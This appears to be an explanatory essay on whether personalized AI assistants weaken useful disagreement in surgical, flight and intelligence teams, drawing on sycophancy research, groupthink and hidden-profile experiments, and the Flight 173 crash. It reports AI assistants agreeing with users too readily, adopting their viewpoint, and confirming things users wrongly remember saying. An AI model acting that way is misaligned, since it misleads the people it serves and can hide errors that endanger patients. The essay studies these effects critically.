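# Personalized AI assistants and disagreement in high-stakes teams

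## How could a personal AI assistant weaken disagreement in a team?

Surgical crews, flight crews and intelligence analysts do work in which one person's mistake can kill people, and they rely on colleagues to point it out. Such dissent, which means stating a view that differs from the one the team or its leader currently favors, helps when it leads to productive disagreement, which brings out information or doubts that improve the team's decision. Companies have been giving AI assistants (chatbots built on large language models) the ability to remember users and tailor answers to them. If every member of a team uses such an assistant for the same decision, disagreement among them might become rarer, or it might continue but do less good.

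Suppose a surgeon, an anesthetist and a nurse are due to operate on a 70-year-old man in the morning. They plan to inject anesthetic into his spine, which can cause dangerous bleeding in a patient whose blood clots slowly. The plan assumes that he stopped taking his blood thinner three days ago. While admitting him, the nurse hears the patient mention a tablet he took yesterday, though he may have meant a different drug. That evening, all three consult their own AI assistants. The surgeon asks for reasons to go ahead, the anesthetist asks for a check of the plan, and the nurse asks whether the surgeon will already have dealt with the blood thinner. The nurse's assistant has a year of conversations in which the nurse has complained about late cancellations and praised this surgeon's care. It replies that such an experienced surgeon will almost certainly have checked. The next morning, the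 nurse has only a few seconds to mention the tablet before the operation begins.

### How an assistant comes to fit its user

A personalized assistant is one whose answers depend on a single user's stored profile, memory or past conversations. Avi Staiman and Hong Zhou explain in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog on academic publishing, that many systems personalize answers when the user sends a request. The software gives the model saved memories, the user's standing instructions, earlier conversations and relevant files along with the new question, so nobody had to train a special model for the nurse. Some products also keep a profile, a short summary of the user drawn from past chats. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) note in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* that Google's Gemini can also draw on a person's web search history and that Meta's assistant uses activity on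 Facebook and Instagram. Because this material is stored, the assistant can take an opinion the nurse typed once, in a bad mood, and treat it months later as a settled fact about him.

Much of this fitting is harmless or even helpful. An anesthetist wants doses and intervals without a definition of anesthesia, while a nurse new to the ward may want the same warning with the reasoning explained. An assistant that adapts to role, knowledge or style can make an unwelcome fact easier to take in. But when it adapts to a person's opinions, the profile starts to influence which evidence the answer includes and how much weight the caveats get. Staiman and Zhou want systems to visibly separate adjustments to tone, length and format from adaptation to the user's beliefs and earlier conclusions. In MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain also says developers can personalize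 a model in many ways without making it overly agreeable, though he says separating the two still needs work.

Removing a user's opinions from the assistant's profile of them may be hard to do cleanly, because an entry like "Experienced surgeon, dislikes cancelling" is partly a role and partly an opinion. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) also found that models agreed too readily even after reading a conversation with a different persona from the one now asking. If that holds for commercial assistants, removing the opinions would solve only part of the problem.

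This problem is called sycophancy, an AI's tendency to side with its user when the evidence does not warrant it. An assistant that backs a nurse who is right is not being sycophantic, so a study that counted every agreement as a fault would measure the wrong thing. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore speak of inappropriate agreement and grade each reply against a separate label for whether the user's claim is sound.

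An assistant can be sycophantic without flattering the user. Jain and colleagues distinguish agreement sycophancy, where the model is too affirming, from perspective sycophancy, where the answer adopts the user's viewpoint without endorsing it. Suppose the surgeon's assistant never calls her plan sound but gives her a summary of the research that treats postponing as the choice that needs justification. She would have trouble noticing the slant, because every statement in the summary could be true. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of excessive personalization, adds a kind specific to assistants with memory, in which the model confirms something the user wrongly remembers telling it. The nurse might ask, "Didn't I tell you last week that he'd stopped the tablets?" and the assistant might say yes, even though the nurse had never mentioned it.

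### The worry as a chain of claims

The argument that personalized assistants make teams less safe needs all of the following to be true:

1. Disagreement catches errors that the team would otherwise act on.
2. Personalized assistants agree with their users too readily.
3. This agreement changes what users think, or how sure they are of it.
4. People changed in this way speak or listen differently when the team meets.
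5. As a result the team misses more errors.

Evidence supports several of these individually, but it comes from different people doing different tasks with different assistants. On the value of speaking up, the American College of Surgeons article *Psychological Safety in the OR Improves Outcomes and Performance* (McCartney, 2024) describes growing evidence against surgeons' old habit of discouraging questions and error reports. On excessive agreement, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a matching user profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models.

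The effect on users is more contested. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, report that a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant left people less willing to take responsibility in a personal conflict and repair it. But in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a measurably sycophantic chatbot still left its users' choices less polarized. One hypothesis in that paper is that the chatbot's agreeable wording came with enough real information to outweigh the wording's effect. The same could happen to the surgeon if her assistant praised the plan in its opening line but mentioned the bleeding risk in its third paragraph, and she read that far.

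The claims about what people then do in a team meeting, and whether the team catches fewer errors, rest mostly on inference. The full argument deserves less confidence than any single step because all five claims must be true. If each claim has an 80 percent chance of being true when the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent.

### Entrenchment, withholding and convergence

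"Weakens disagreement" can mean several things, and they leave different traces.

Entrenchment happens when a member becomes surer of a view and less willing to revise it. In the invented case, the nurse does speak up, but the surgeon spent the previous evening collecting reasons to go ahead, phrased in her own vocabulary, and has an answer ready for him. The nurse may have been collecting reasons too. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports experiments that put the same personal conflict to a chatbot twice, once from each side. A version set up to be strongly sycophantic told both parties that they were not at fault in 998 of 1,591 pairs, or 63 percent. No ordinary assistant has instructions like that, and the experiments did not measure what two real opponents would do after reading the verdicts. Still, two colleagues who had each received such a verdict could easily argue more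 than before, and they would be less likely to learn anything from the argument.

The best argument for not worrying about agreeable assistants came from a reader of Staiman and Zhou's article, who commented that science has always relied on people with strong and differing biases. The reader concluded that assistants that feed each person's own bias do no harm to a team whose members start from different beliefs and can learn from feedback. This seems partly right, since a surgeon and a nurse who each press their own case will raise more considerations than two people who agree. But the argument depends on members being able to learn from feedback, and entrenchment is the loss of that ability. The optimist and the pessimist therefore disagree about whether agreeable assistants make people argue harder or make them stop updating, and the assistants might do only one of these.

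Withholding means that a member has a doubt or a differing view and does not voice it. Here the nurse still half-suspects the tablet was the blood thinner, but says nothing because his assistant's reassurance has made speaking up feel unnecessary. The closest evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). In one study, 592 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. After the sycophantic chat, people felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (by 0.26 standard deviations) and expected to need more effort to make the other person understand (by 0.18). Both effects were small, and a separate three-week study by the same group found no drop in the time people spent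 with others. The nurse's situation also differs because he has a professional duty to report what he heard, whereas someone with a relationship problem may stop talking about it whenever they like.

An agreeable assistant could also strengthen disagreement. If the nurse had typed "I think he took his blood thinner yesterday and nobody has noticed," the assistant would have agreed just as readily, and the nurse might have been more willing to raise his doubt than he would have been alone. Sycophancy may silence or embolden a junior member depending on whether he expresses deference or suspicion to the assistant. Nobody seems to have measured this in a working team.

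Convergence means that members arrive at the same view because they drew on the same source, so the doubt never forms. Suppose all three assistants run on the same model, and its answers wrongly state that one day without this blood thinner is enough. The surgeon, the anesthetist and the nurse each read this in a style that suits them. When the patient mentions taking a tablet yesterday, the nurse sees no problem. Convergence does not require sycophancy, so it can do damage even if the second claim in the chain is false. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, raised a related concern when he told Defense One (2026) that language models tend to enforce one linear style of reasoning, which may discourage experienced intelligence analysts from the intuitive methods they use to spot rare exceptions.

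Personalization may actually protect against convergence. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated communities of researchers searching for good combinations of decisions in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*. Giving everyone the same advice pushed the community toward a single approach too early, except under narrow conditions. Advice fitted to each researcher's situation could keep approaches diverse, and it helped across a wider range of problems. However, the simulated assistants adapted to each researcher's problem, and the researchers had no opinions for them to flatter. An assistant that adapts only its style would leave a shared mistake in place, and perhaps make it harder to recognize as shared, because each team member would have read it in different words.

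The three routes make different predictions about what an observer would find:

| Route | Members' private views | Open disagreement | If the leader asks everyone for doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment | Different, and firmer than before | The same or more | Doubts come out, but few people change their minds |
| Withholding | At least one member has a doubt | Less | The doubt comes out and can still change the plan |
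| Convergence | The same | Less | Nobody has a doubt to offer |

A hospital that only counted how often staff spoke up would record entrenchment as an improvement. It would also be unable to distinguish withheld dissent from convergence, because staff are quiet in both cases. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), a study of AI agents rather than people, uses a method that would distinguish them. Each agent gives a public answer and a private recommendation that the others never see, and a difference between the two indicates withheld dissent. Human teams could do the same by having each member write a sealed answer before the meeting. If the members' private answers matched, that alone would not prove convergence, because people also agree when the evidence is clear. The observer would need to compare them with similar teams without assistants.

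### Who has raised the worry, and the experiment nobody seems to have run

Joshi (2024), in *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?*, asks how users should trade agreeableness against exposure to other perspectives. Kwik (2025), in *Digital Yes-Men*, theorizes that sycophantic military planning tools would worsen commanders' existing biases in the short term and lead whole organizations to trust the tools too much in the long term. A Royal Navy medical officer, in Wavell Room's *Bullshit & Botshit* (2025), connects the danger to the Chilcot inquiry into Britain's part in the Iraq war, which found that officials had presented judgments with unjustified certainty and that nobody had challenged them. The officer concludes that as AI makes a commander more certain, the surrounding team must become readier to object. Srivatsan (2026), a retired Indian naval officer, fears in *Algorithmic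 Doctrinal Reinforcement* that command culture will instead reward agreement with the machine and treat officers who question it as eccentrics.

In TechTarget's *AI sycophancy*, the analyst Kashyap Kompella describes an executive who tells a chatbot that a colleague is being obstructive and gets back a polished version of the complaint. The company may then discipline the person who saw the flaw in its strategy. In terms of the three routes, the leader's entrenchment would teach everyone else to withhold objections. OSINT Combine, which sells courses to intelligence analysts, tells them to be as suspicious of an AI's agreement as of its errors. It also suggests small teams in which one person presents AI-assisted work and the others challenge it.

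These arguments deserve some weight because they come from people who know their institutions, but none of them includes an experiment on teams. Most also concern a single user, usually the person in charge. They barely cover subordinates, such as nurses, who have their own assistants.

No published experiment appears to have given each member of a professional team an assistant tuned to that member's views and then counted the errors the team caught. Two recent studies come close. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave members of three-person online groups private AI helpers, and those groups found the right answer more often than groups without AI. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, had people talk privately with an AI before a group discussion, and the quality of the discussion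 rose. So private conversations with an AI need not harm the group discussion that follows. But neither study tested an assistant that had learned its user's opinions. Córdova and colleagues' helpers nudged quiet members and played devil's advocate, and Li and colleagues instructed theirs to stay neutral.

A direct test would give some teams assistants fitted to each member's opinions, others assistants fitted only to role and style, and others the same assistant with no memory. Each team would face a planted error that only one member was in a position to see. The test would also need teams with no AI, because assistants could make a team talk less without flattering anyone. *AI: Not Always a Team Player*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a simulation in which AI that helped people with their individual jobs improved team learning at first. After about five weeks, however,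 the members had become so specialized that they talked less and the team's shared knowledge shrank.

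## When does disagreement help a group find its errors?

The best-known argument that groups need disagreement comes from Irving Janis, a research psychologist at Yale. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), Janis studied foreign-policy disasters, including the American failure to anticipate the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 and President Johnson's conduct of the Vietnam War. He concluded that the people in charge had wanted agreement so badly that they stopped weighing the alternatives realistically. He called this groupthink. If Janis was right, anything that makes disagreement rarer should make such disasters more likely, but later research supports a narrower claim.

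### Groupthink and its critics

Janis thought groupthink began with cohesion, meaning that members valued the group and wanted to stay on good terms. In his view, cohesion led to groupthink only when combined with faults in how the group worked or with a stressful situation. Such faults included isolation from outsiders, a leader who announced a preference at the start, or no agreed method for comparing options. The stress could come from an outside threat, a recent failure or a hard moral choice, for example.

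Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable and do not question the group's morality. They explain away warnings and dismiss opponents as evil or stupid. They censor their own doubts, take silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who objects. Some act as what Janis called mindguards, keeping unwelcome information from the rest. Members who censor themselves are withholding their doubts from the group, and nobody notices because the others take their silence for agreement.

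The theory of groupthink is well known, but researchers published fewer than two dozen studies directly on it between 1972 and 1998. Janis chose his cases knowing their outcomes, so they cannot show how often close, confident groups with the same symptoms decided well. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller (1993) objected that the theory assumes, among other things, that groups meet mainly to reach good decisions and that preventing groupthink will improve those decisions. A cabinet may also meet to commit its members to a policy, and a show of unity is useful for that purpose.

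Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, also point out that groupthink researchers have mostly relied on ratings made after the event. Someone who knows a decision went badly and believes bad decisions come from too little argument may remember less argument than there was. Janis's symptoms are still a reasonable list of things to watch for in a meeting, but they are weak evidence that more disagreement would have prevented the Bay of Pigs invasion.

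### Facts that only one person holds

A group can also go wrong when nobody is afraid to speak. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in 1985 with a task that psychologists now call a hidden profile, whose right answer appears only when members pool facts that each holds alone. Suppose the surgeon, the anesthetist and the nurse from the invented case each know three things about their patient:

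| Fact | Points toward | Surgeon | Anesthetist | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His notes say he stopped the blood thinner three days ago | Going ahead | Knows | Knows | Knows |
| His pain is getting worse | Going ahead | Knows | Knows | Knows |
| His daughter says he mixes up his pills | Waiting | Knows | | |
| A new test suggests his kidneys clear the drug slowly | Waiting | | Knows | |
| He mentioned taking a tablet yesterday | Waiting | | | Knows |

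Each of them has two reasons to go ahead and one to wait, so if they voted, all three would vote to go ahead. Between them, though, they have two reasons to go ahead and three to wait. A count is only a rough guide because some reasons matter more than others, but here the private facts also strengthen each other. A tablet is more worrying in a man who mixes up his pills, and even more so if his kidneys are slow. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the same pattern of facts to three people judging a suspect, and notes that a real group could reach the right verdict by laying out all the evidence, whereas a tally of their separate opinions would not.

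In practice, groups tend to talk about what everybody already knows, partly because a fact that more people know has more chances to come up. Suppose each member independently has a 50 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know. The nurse's fact about the tablet then comes up half the time. The stopped blood thinner comes up unless all three people leave it out, so its chance is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 percent.

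Groups also receive shared facts more favorably. When the surgeon mentions the notes, the other two can confirm them because they have read them too, but nobody can confirm what the nurse heard. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged shared facts to be more credible and more important than unshared ones. Members also tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer. Some groups hardly discuss facts, because they compare preferences, notice that they agree and stop.

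In Stasser and Titus's experiment, 83 percent of groups found the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18 percent did when the information formed a hidden profile. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) later combined 65 such studies. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups were eight times less likely to find the best option with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the information. Bigger groups did not reliably do better. They talked longer, but a larger share of what they discussed was information everyone already had.

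Lack of effort does not seem to explain this. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups had financial incentives and their members wanted the same things from the choice, but they still picked an inferior option most of the time.

Sharing every fact may not be enough either. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave people partial information and then had them read a record of a discussion that revealed all the facts. The readers still hardly ever solved the hidden profile. They tended to accept facts that fitted their first choice and to examine the others more critically. Entrenchment would make this worse. A surgeon who has grown surer of her plan overnight could hear about the tablet, the pills and the kidney test and find something wrong with each.

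### What happened when groups began with different opinions

Stasser and Titus expected conflict to help groups solve hidden profiles. In some of their four-person groups, they gave two members facts that favored one wrong option and the other two members facts that favored a different wrong option. Of these groups, 12 percent found the right answer, compared with 24 percent of groups in which all four members' facts favored the same wrong option. But a later count showed that at most 15 of 57 groups had held the intended mix of opinions, because members did not always prefer the option their facts were meant to favor.

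Schulz-Hardt and colleagues got around this by asking people for their opinions before putting them into groups. They recruited students in Germany to play a committee choosing a long-haul pilot for an airline, and analyzed 135 groups of three. Each of the four candidates had ten attributes, such as an excellent ability to concentrate for long periods or a reputation as a know-it-all. The best candidate had seven good attributes and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad.

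In the hidden-profile groups, each student saw only six attributes per candidate. The researchers chose the attributes so that the best candidate appeared to have three good points and three bad, while each rival appeared to have four good and two bad. The students studied their sheets, privately named a favorite and handed everything in. The researchers then put them into groups with different mixes of favorites and asked each group for a unanimous decision.

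| Group | Number of groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone had seen all the facts | 19 | 100% |
| All three favored the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Two favored one wrong candidate, one favored another | 26 | 27% |
| Each favored a different wrong candidate | 20 | 25% |
| Two favored the same wrong candidate, one favored the best | 20 | 65% |
| Two favored different wrong candidates, one favored the best | 22 | 59% |

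(The paper's chart prints 28 percent where this table has 27, but its counts imply 7 groups out of 26.)

Groups that began in agreement on a wrong candidate almost never chose the best one. When members favored different wrong candidates, 12 of 46 groups (26 percent) chose the best one. A vote on initial preferences could not have produced that result, because nobody in those groups had initially favored the best candidate. When one member did, the rate rose to 62 percent. That is also higher than voting would suggest, since a lone supporter had one vote in three and, in this experiment, too few facts to prove the case alone.

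The recordings suggest why the mixed groups did better. Groups with differing opinions talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71 percent of the available facts. Groups that began in agreement talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54 percent. One of them mentioned no facts, because its members stopped once they saw that they had the same favorite. People who disagreed had to give reasons, and while doing so they brought up good points about a candidate nobody had been defending. The amount of discussion about the best candidate statistically accounted for the mixed groups' advantage. Whether one person disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed made no clear difference to the final decision.

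Schulz-Hardt and colleagues call these differing opinions dissent, although the students had not yet voiced them to each other. Their experiment therefore tests what happens when people arrive with different views and are free to argue. It also suggests what a group loses when its members' views converge. In the 28 groups that began in agreement, the shared facts had misled all three members into the same view, so asking them for their doubts would probably have achieved little.

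The finding that disagreement helps even when everyone is wrong is less secure than it looks in the table. Its p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect) was 0.044, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05. It would have missed the cutoff if 11 of those 46 groups had succeeded instead of 12. The benefit of having one member who favors the right answer rests on a much larger difference, but the researchers could not assign people entirely at random. They had to use the few students who had liked the best candidate from the start, and those students may have been unusual in other ways.

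The students also had easier conditions than a hospital team would. None of them had formal authority over the others, and they had no fixed time limit. The instructions told them that one candidate was clearly the best and that each of them held facts the others lacked. A surgical team isn't given this kind of information, so its members have to decide whether there is anything to look for while carrying out the operation.

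### Why surveys of working teams find no general benefit

Researchers who study work teams usually ask members how much they disagree and compare the answers with the team's performance. They separate task conflict, which is disagreement about the work, from relationship conflict, which is personal friction. By 2000, management textbooks were teaching that task conflict was mostly useful and relationship conflict harmful.

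De Dreu and Weingart (2003), in *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction*, combined the available studies and found that both task conflict and relationship conflict went with worse team performance. Across 26 studies, the average correlation between task conflict and performance was −0.20 (later reviews quote −0.23), where −1 is a perfect negative relationship and 0 is none. Frank de Wit, Lindred Greer and Karen Jehn repeated the analysis in 2012 with 116 studies. The average correlation was −0.01, or practically zero, as de Wit (2013) reports in *The paradox of intragroup conflict*.

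The largest of these reviews, *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* by Yuan, Yin and Sun, covers 211 samples and more than 17,000 teams. It found an average correlation of −0.09 between task conflict and team performance. Taken at face value, task conflict would account for less than 1 percent of the variation in performance between teams. But the correlation varies widely. The review estimates that it is between −0.48 and +0.30 in about 80 percent of settings, so disagreement goes with much worse work in some settings and better work in others.

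These reviews rule out simply advising teams to argue more. They do not contradict the pilot experiment, partly because they measure something else. In a typical survey, team members report how often their group disagrees about its work. A failing project gives a team plenty to disagree about, so poor performance may be causing some of the conflict. Yuan and colleagues found a more negative relationship between disagreement and performance in studies where team members rated their own performance, which suggests that a general bad mood affects how they report both.

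A survey like this might miss the nurse's remark. If he mentioned the tablet and the anesthetist looked into it and the team postponed the operation, perhaps nobody would remember the exchange as a conflict. The questionnaires are probably better at picking up arguments that dragged on.

The reviews also mix different kinds of success. Yuan and colleagues found that task conflict had a correlation of −0.21 with general team effectiveness, meaning how well teams met their goals, and +0.19 with decision quality. The positive correlation points the same way as the laboratory result, but it comes from only eight samples, and the plausible range for the average runs from −0.29 to +0.67. De Wit likewise found a more favorable relationship in studies that measured decision quality. *The Myth of Productive Conflict*, an article from Yuan's business school, UIC Business, states that all forms of conflict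 undermine team outcomes. That fits the overall averages, but the data on decision quality are too limited to show either harm or benefit.

### When disagreement is worth its cost

Hidden-profile experiments are designed so that the facts all members share point to the wrong choice, which means a group has a lot to gain by looking further. When all the students in the pilot experiment had the full facts, every group chose correctly, and a longer argument would only have used up time. The value of disagreement therefore depends on how often a team's first impression is wrong in a way that its own members could discover. None of these studies estimates how often this happens in surgery, aviation or intelligence work.

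In the pilot experiment, groups whose members favored different wrong candidates talked for about 10 minutes longer than groups that began in agreement, and they were right 19 percentage points more often. By a rough calculation, that is nearly an hour of extra discussion for each additional right answer. If only one decision in twenty contains a trap and the team spends 10 more minutes arguing over every decision, each error caught would take about 18 hours of extra discussion. Most people would accept that to prevent bleeding around a patient's spine, but no hospital could make every routine choice this way. Raising a specific fact takes far less time, since the nurse needs about five seconds to mention the tablet.

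Sharing information also has a more consistent link to good team performance than conflict does. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch) combined 72 studies and found that teams that shared more information performed better under all the conditions compared. Disagreement seems to be productive mainly when it makes people share what they know. Two colleagues who restate their positions for half an hour go through all the strain of disagreeing and gain little from it.

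The most consistent warning, found in all three reviews, is that task conflict correlated less favorably with performance when it occurred alongside personal friction, or relationship conflict. People can easily hear a challenge to their plan as a judgment on their competence. De Wit reports an average correlation of −0.45 between task conflict and trust within the team, much stronger than the overall average correlation between task conflict and performance in any of the three reviews. Distrust may cause some of the conflict, so the figure does not show how much trust an argument destroys. But a surgical team has to work together again the next day, and a nurse whose warning started an argument may not voice the next one.

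The intensity of a disagreement probably matters as well. De Dreu and Weingart describe an experiment by Peter Carnevale and Tahira Probst (1998) in which people who expected a cooperative negotiation thought more flexibly than people who expected no conflict. Those who expected a hostile negotiation thought much less flexibly. Mild opposition may make people think, while hostile conflict takes up the attention they need to do so.

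Advice about which teams should argue has weaker support. Studies conflict on whether to encourage debate on complex problems and discourage it on routine work. Yuan and colleagues found the most negative relationship in production and service teams, which is consistent with that advice, but De Dreu and Weingart had found that conflict did more damage in complex tasks, and de Wit found no reliable difference. De Wit also found that top management teams fared better with task conflict than teams lower down, but Yuan and colleagues could not confirm this with more data. A hospital could not safely use these results to justify encouraging debate among surgeons while expecting nurses to comply.

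Schulz-Hardt and colleagues add that differing opinions help only if people express them. They suggest that leaders invite views instead of directing the discussion, and they cite an earlier experiment in which a norm of critical discussion improved decisions on hidden profiles. Appointing a devil's advocate may also help, although in *Uncovering hidden profiles* the groups that did so had more personal conflict as well as better decisions.

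Under a norm of critical discussion, the nurse would only have to say that the patient mentioned a tablet, and the anesthetist would have to connect the tablet with the kidney test. The nurse would not have to oppose the surgeon, or even believe that she was wrong.

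## Why do people in cockpits and operating rooms stay silent when they see an error?

On December 28, 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, for an hour in clear weather, ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb. Ten of the 189 people aboard died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the flight from its cockpit voice recorder. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979) and the timed text reprinted in *Close-Up* on the aviation news site AVweb show that the two junior crew members brought up fuel repeatedly, but neither told the captain to land until an engine failed.

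### How Flight 173 ran out of fuel

Shortly after 5 p.m., the crew lowered the landing gear and felt a thump and a jolt. Only the nose wheel's light turned green. The captain broke off the approach and circled at 5,000 feet while the crew ran its checks. Mechanical indicators on the wings showed that the main wheels were down, and in that case the airline's manual let the captain land at his discretion. The plane had about 13,300 pounds of fuel and was burning some 220 pounds a minute, which gave it roughly an hour. At 5:44 the captain agreed with the company that he would land at about 6:05. He gave the flight attendants no deadline for preparing the passengers.

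At 5:46 the first officer, who was flying, asked the flight engineer how much fuel they had, and the engineer said 5,000 pounds. Two minutes later the first officer asked the captain and got the same figure. At 5:50 the captain told the engineer to calculate their landing weight after another fifteen minutes of flying. "Fifteen minutes?" asked the first officer. The engineer said it was "not enough" and that fifteen minutes would run them really low on fuel. The captain kept to his plan, and within half a minute the engineer had given him the figures he wanted. Nobody gave a plainer warning before the engines began to fail.

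At 5:57 the captain sent the engineer, whose job included watching the fuel, to check on the cabin. He came back four minutes later. At 6:02 he told the captain, "We got about three on the fuel and that's it." Three thousand pounds was enough for about 14 minutes of flight, and the airport was five nautical miles away. The captain responded with an instruction about the fuel pumps in case the gear collapsed on touchdown. The plane kept flying away from the runway.

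Shortly after 6:06 the captain said they would go in to land. At almost the same time, the first officer noticed an engine failing and told him. The captain asked why, then asked again, and the first officer said, "Fuel." They were nearly 19 nautical miles from the airport, and within seven minutes the other engines were failing too.

United's manual already instructed every crew member to tell the captain immediately if they noticed a departure from safe practice. The NTSB described the first officer's comments as subtle, and it criticized the engineer for reporting how much fuel remained without saying how much time that left or that they should hurry. The captain had told the company he expected to land with 4,000 pounds of fuel, so "about three" may have sounded to him as if the plan was running slightly late.

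The NTSB did not decide whether the two men failed to understand the danger or failed to communicate it. The engineer clearly had doubts at 5:50. The first officer's view is harder to judge, because his questions suggest worry, but at 6:01 he accepted a turn away from the airport without mentioning fuel.

### What 37 accidents show about challenging a captain

The NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) covers 37 accidents, including Flight 173, in which the NTSB had held the crew at least partly responsible. It lists 302 errors. Seventy were failures to monitor or challenge, in which one crew member did not catch another's mistake or did not object to it. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, and first officers made 54 of the 70. In 53 of the 70 cases, the NTSB had named the unchallenged mistake as a cause of the accident.

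Poor decisions made up 22 percent of the original mistakes but 40 percent of the unchallenged ones. Most of the unchallenged decisions, 20 out of 28, were failures to act, such as not abandoning an approach that had gone wrong. A first officer who sees the captain set the wrong switch has an obvious moment to speak, but there is no such moment when the captain keeps failing to act. The NTSB suggested that first officers wait to challenge the captain, hoping he will soon correct the error. This fits Flight 173 well, since it would be hard to name the minute at which circling stopped being prudent and became a mistake.

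The captain was flying in 30 of the 37 accidents, although captains and first officers usually take turns. This is partly because captains often take the controls in bad weather and do most of the steering on the ground. The NTSB therefore set aside 22 accidents in which circumstances like these might have put the captain at the controls. The captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15. If each pilot had been equally likely to be flying, the chance of the captain flying in at least 13 of the 15 would have been about 0.4 percent.

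The NTSB drew no conclusion from the pattern, which has two possible explanations. One is that captains correct first officers freely, so a plane may be safer when the first officer flies and the captain watches. The other is that flying takes attention. In a NASA simulator experiment, captains took longer to decide to shut down a faulty engine when they were also flying. Neither explanation fits Flight 173, because the first officer was flying, not the captain.

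In 7 of these accidents (44 percent of the 16 with data), the captain and first officer were on their first flight together, compared with an estimated 3 to 11 percent of flights at four airlines the NTSB asked. A first officer who is flying with a captain for the first time has had little chance to learn how that captain takes correction.

These counts have two serious gaps. The NTSB could not tell whether a first officer who said nothing had missed the error or had seen it and kept quiet. The records also leave out every flight that landed safely after the captain listened to a first officer's objection.

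### Rank, hints and the reasons people give

The authority gradient is the difference in rank or status that makes a junior member reluctant to challenge a senior one. The NTSB wrote in its report on Flight 173 that a captain's stature and management style may put subtle pressure on the crew to think as he does. Rank only partly explains why crews stay silent. Before a runway collision in Detroit in 1990, the captain and first officer of one plane had virtually reversed roles, and they failed to stop taxiing as they strayed onto an active runway. A less hierarchical cockpit would not have been enough there, because someone still had to say that they were lost.

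Junior team members who do speak up often only hint at the error. Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu studied how pilots word their corrections and found that captains tend to give commands while first officers tend to hint. A hint lets the captain act without admitting a mistake and lets the first officer retreat if he turns out to be wrong, but a busy captain may not notice it. *Facing hierarchy* describes similar behavior in a simulation where eight obstetrics residents watched their supervisor make a decision that endangered a mother and her baby. Some only reported the clinical facts, much as Flight 173's engineer reported the fuel, while others arranged the facts to sway the supervisor.

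The most direct evidence that people withhold doubts comes from asking them. In *Silence That May Kill*, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) surveyed 1,751 airline crew members about occasions when they could have spoken up. Crew members had stayed silent on half of those occasions. First officers and pursers (the senior flight attendants) were silent most often, followed by other flight attendants and then captains. The main reasons for silence were fear of damaging a relationship, fear of punishment and operational pressure. The survey relied on memory, and people may recall silences that bothered them more readily than remarks that went smoothly. Still, crew members who remember holding back must have had something to say, whereas accident records can't establish whether a silent crew member did.

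Fear of damaging a relationship is understandable between two people who will share a cockpit for the next several hours, but it is a weaker reason for silence when lives are at risk. Even if the nurse in the invented case thinks there is only a 5 percent chance that the tablet was the blood thinner, speaking up is worth a few seconds of embarrassment because it could prevent a bleed that paralyzes the patient. People probably don't weigh the risks this way because the embarrassment is immediate and their own, while the harm is unlikely and would fall on someone else.

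An error in a cockpit can also harm the crew, which may be one reason pilots speak up as much as they do. In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) analyzed transcripts of 172 accidents from 1962 to 2018. Someone on the flight crew raised a concern in all but two. They conclude that researchers have been wrong to treat silence as the central problem, and that colleagues often ignore or reject the warnings they hear. On one cargo flight, for example, the flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the rest of the crew looked for a light on the ground, and the plane stalled and crashed.

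This challenges the usual story, but Noort and colleagues defined "raising a concern" broadly. They counted any mention of a potential danger by anyone on the flight crew, including captains, however late. One of their examples is the first officer of Flight 173 saying "we can't make anything" when the engines were already failing, so by their measure that crew spoke up. A crew member could also have mentioned one danger and kept quiet about a worse one, which a transcript would not show.

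Junior crew members voiced fewer concerns on flights where colleagues had responded badly to concerns, although those responses accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation between flights. Some of the silence that looks like timidity may come from a reasonable guess that speaking up would do little good.

### Psychological safety in the operating room

Amy Edmondson, who studies teams at Harvard Business School, describes psychological safety as the shared belief that speaking up in a team will not be punished. It differs from the authority gradient because a surgeon can outrank everyone in the room and still have a team that expects her to welcome a correction.

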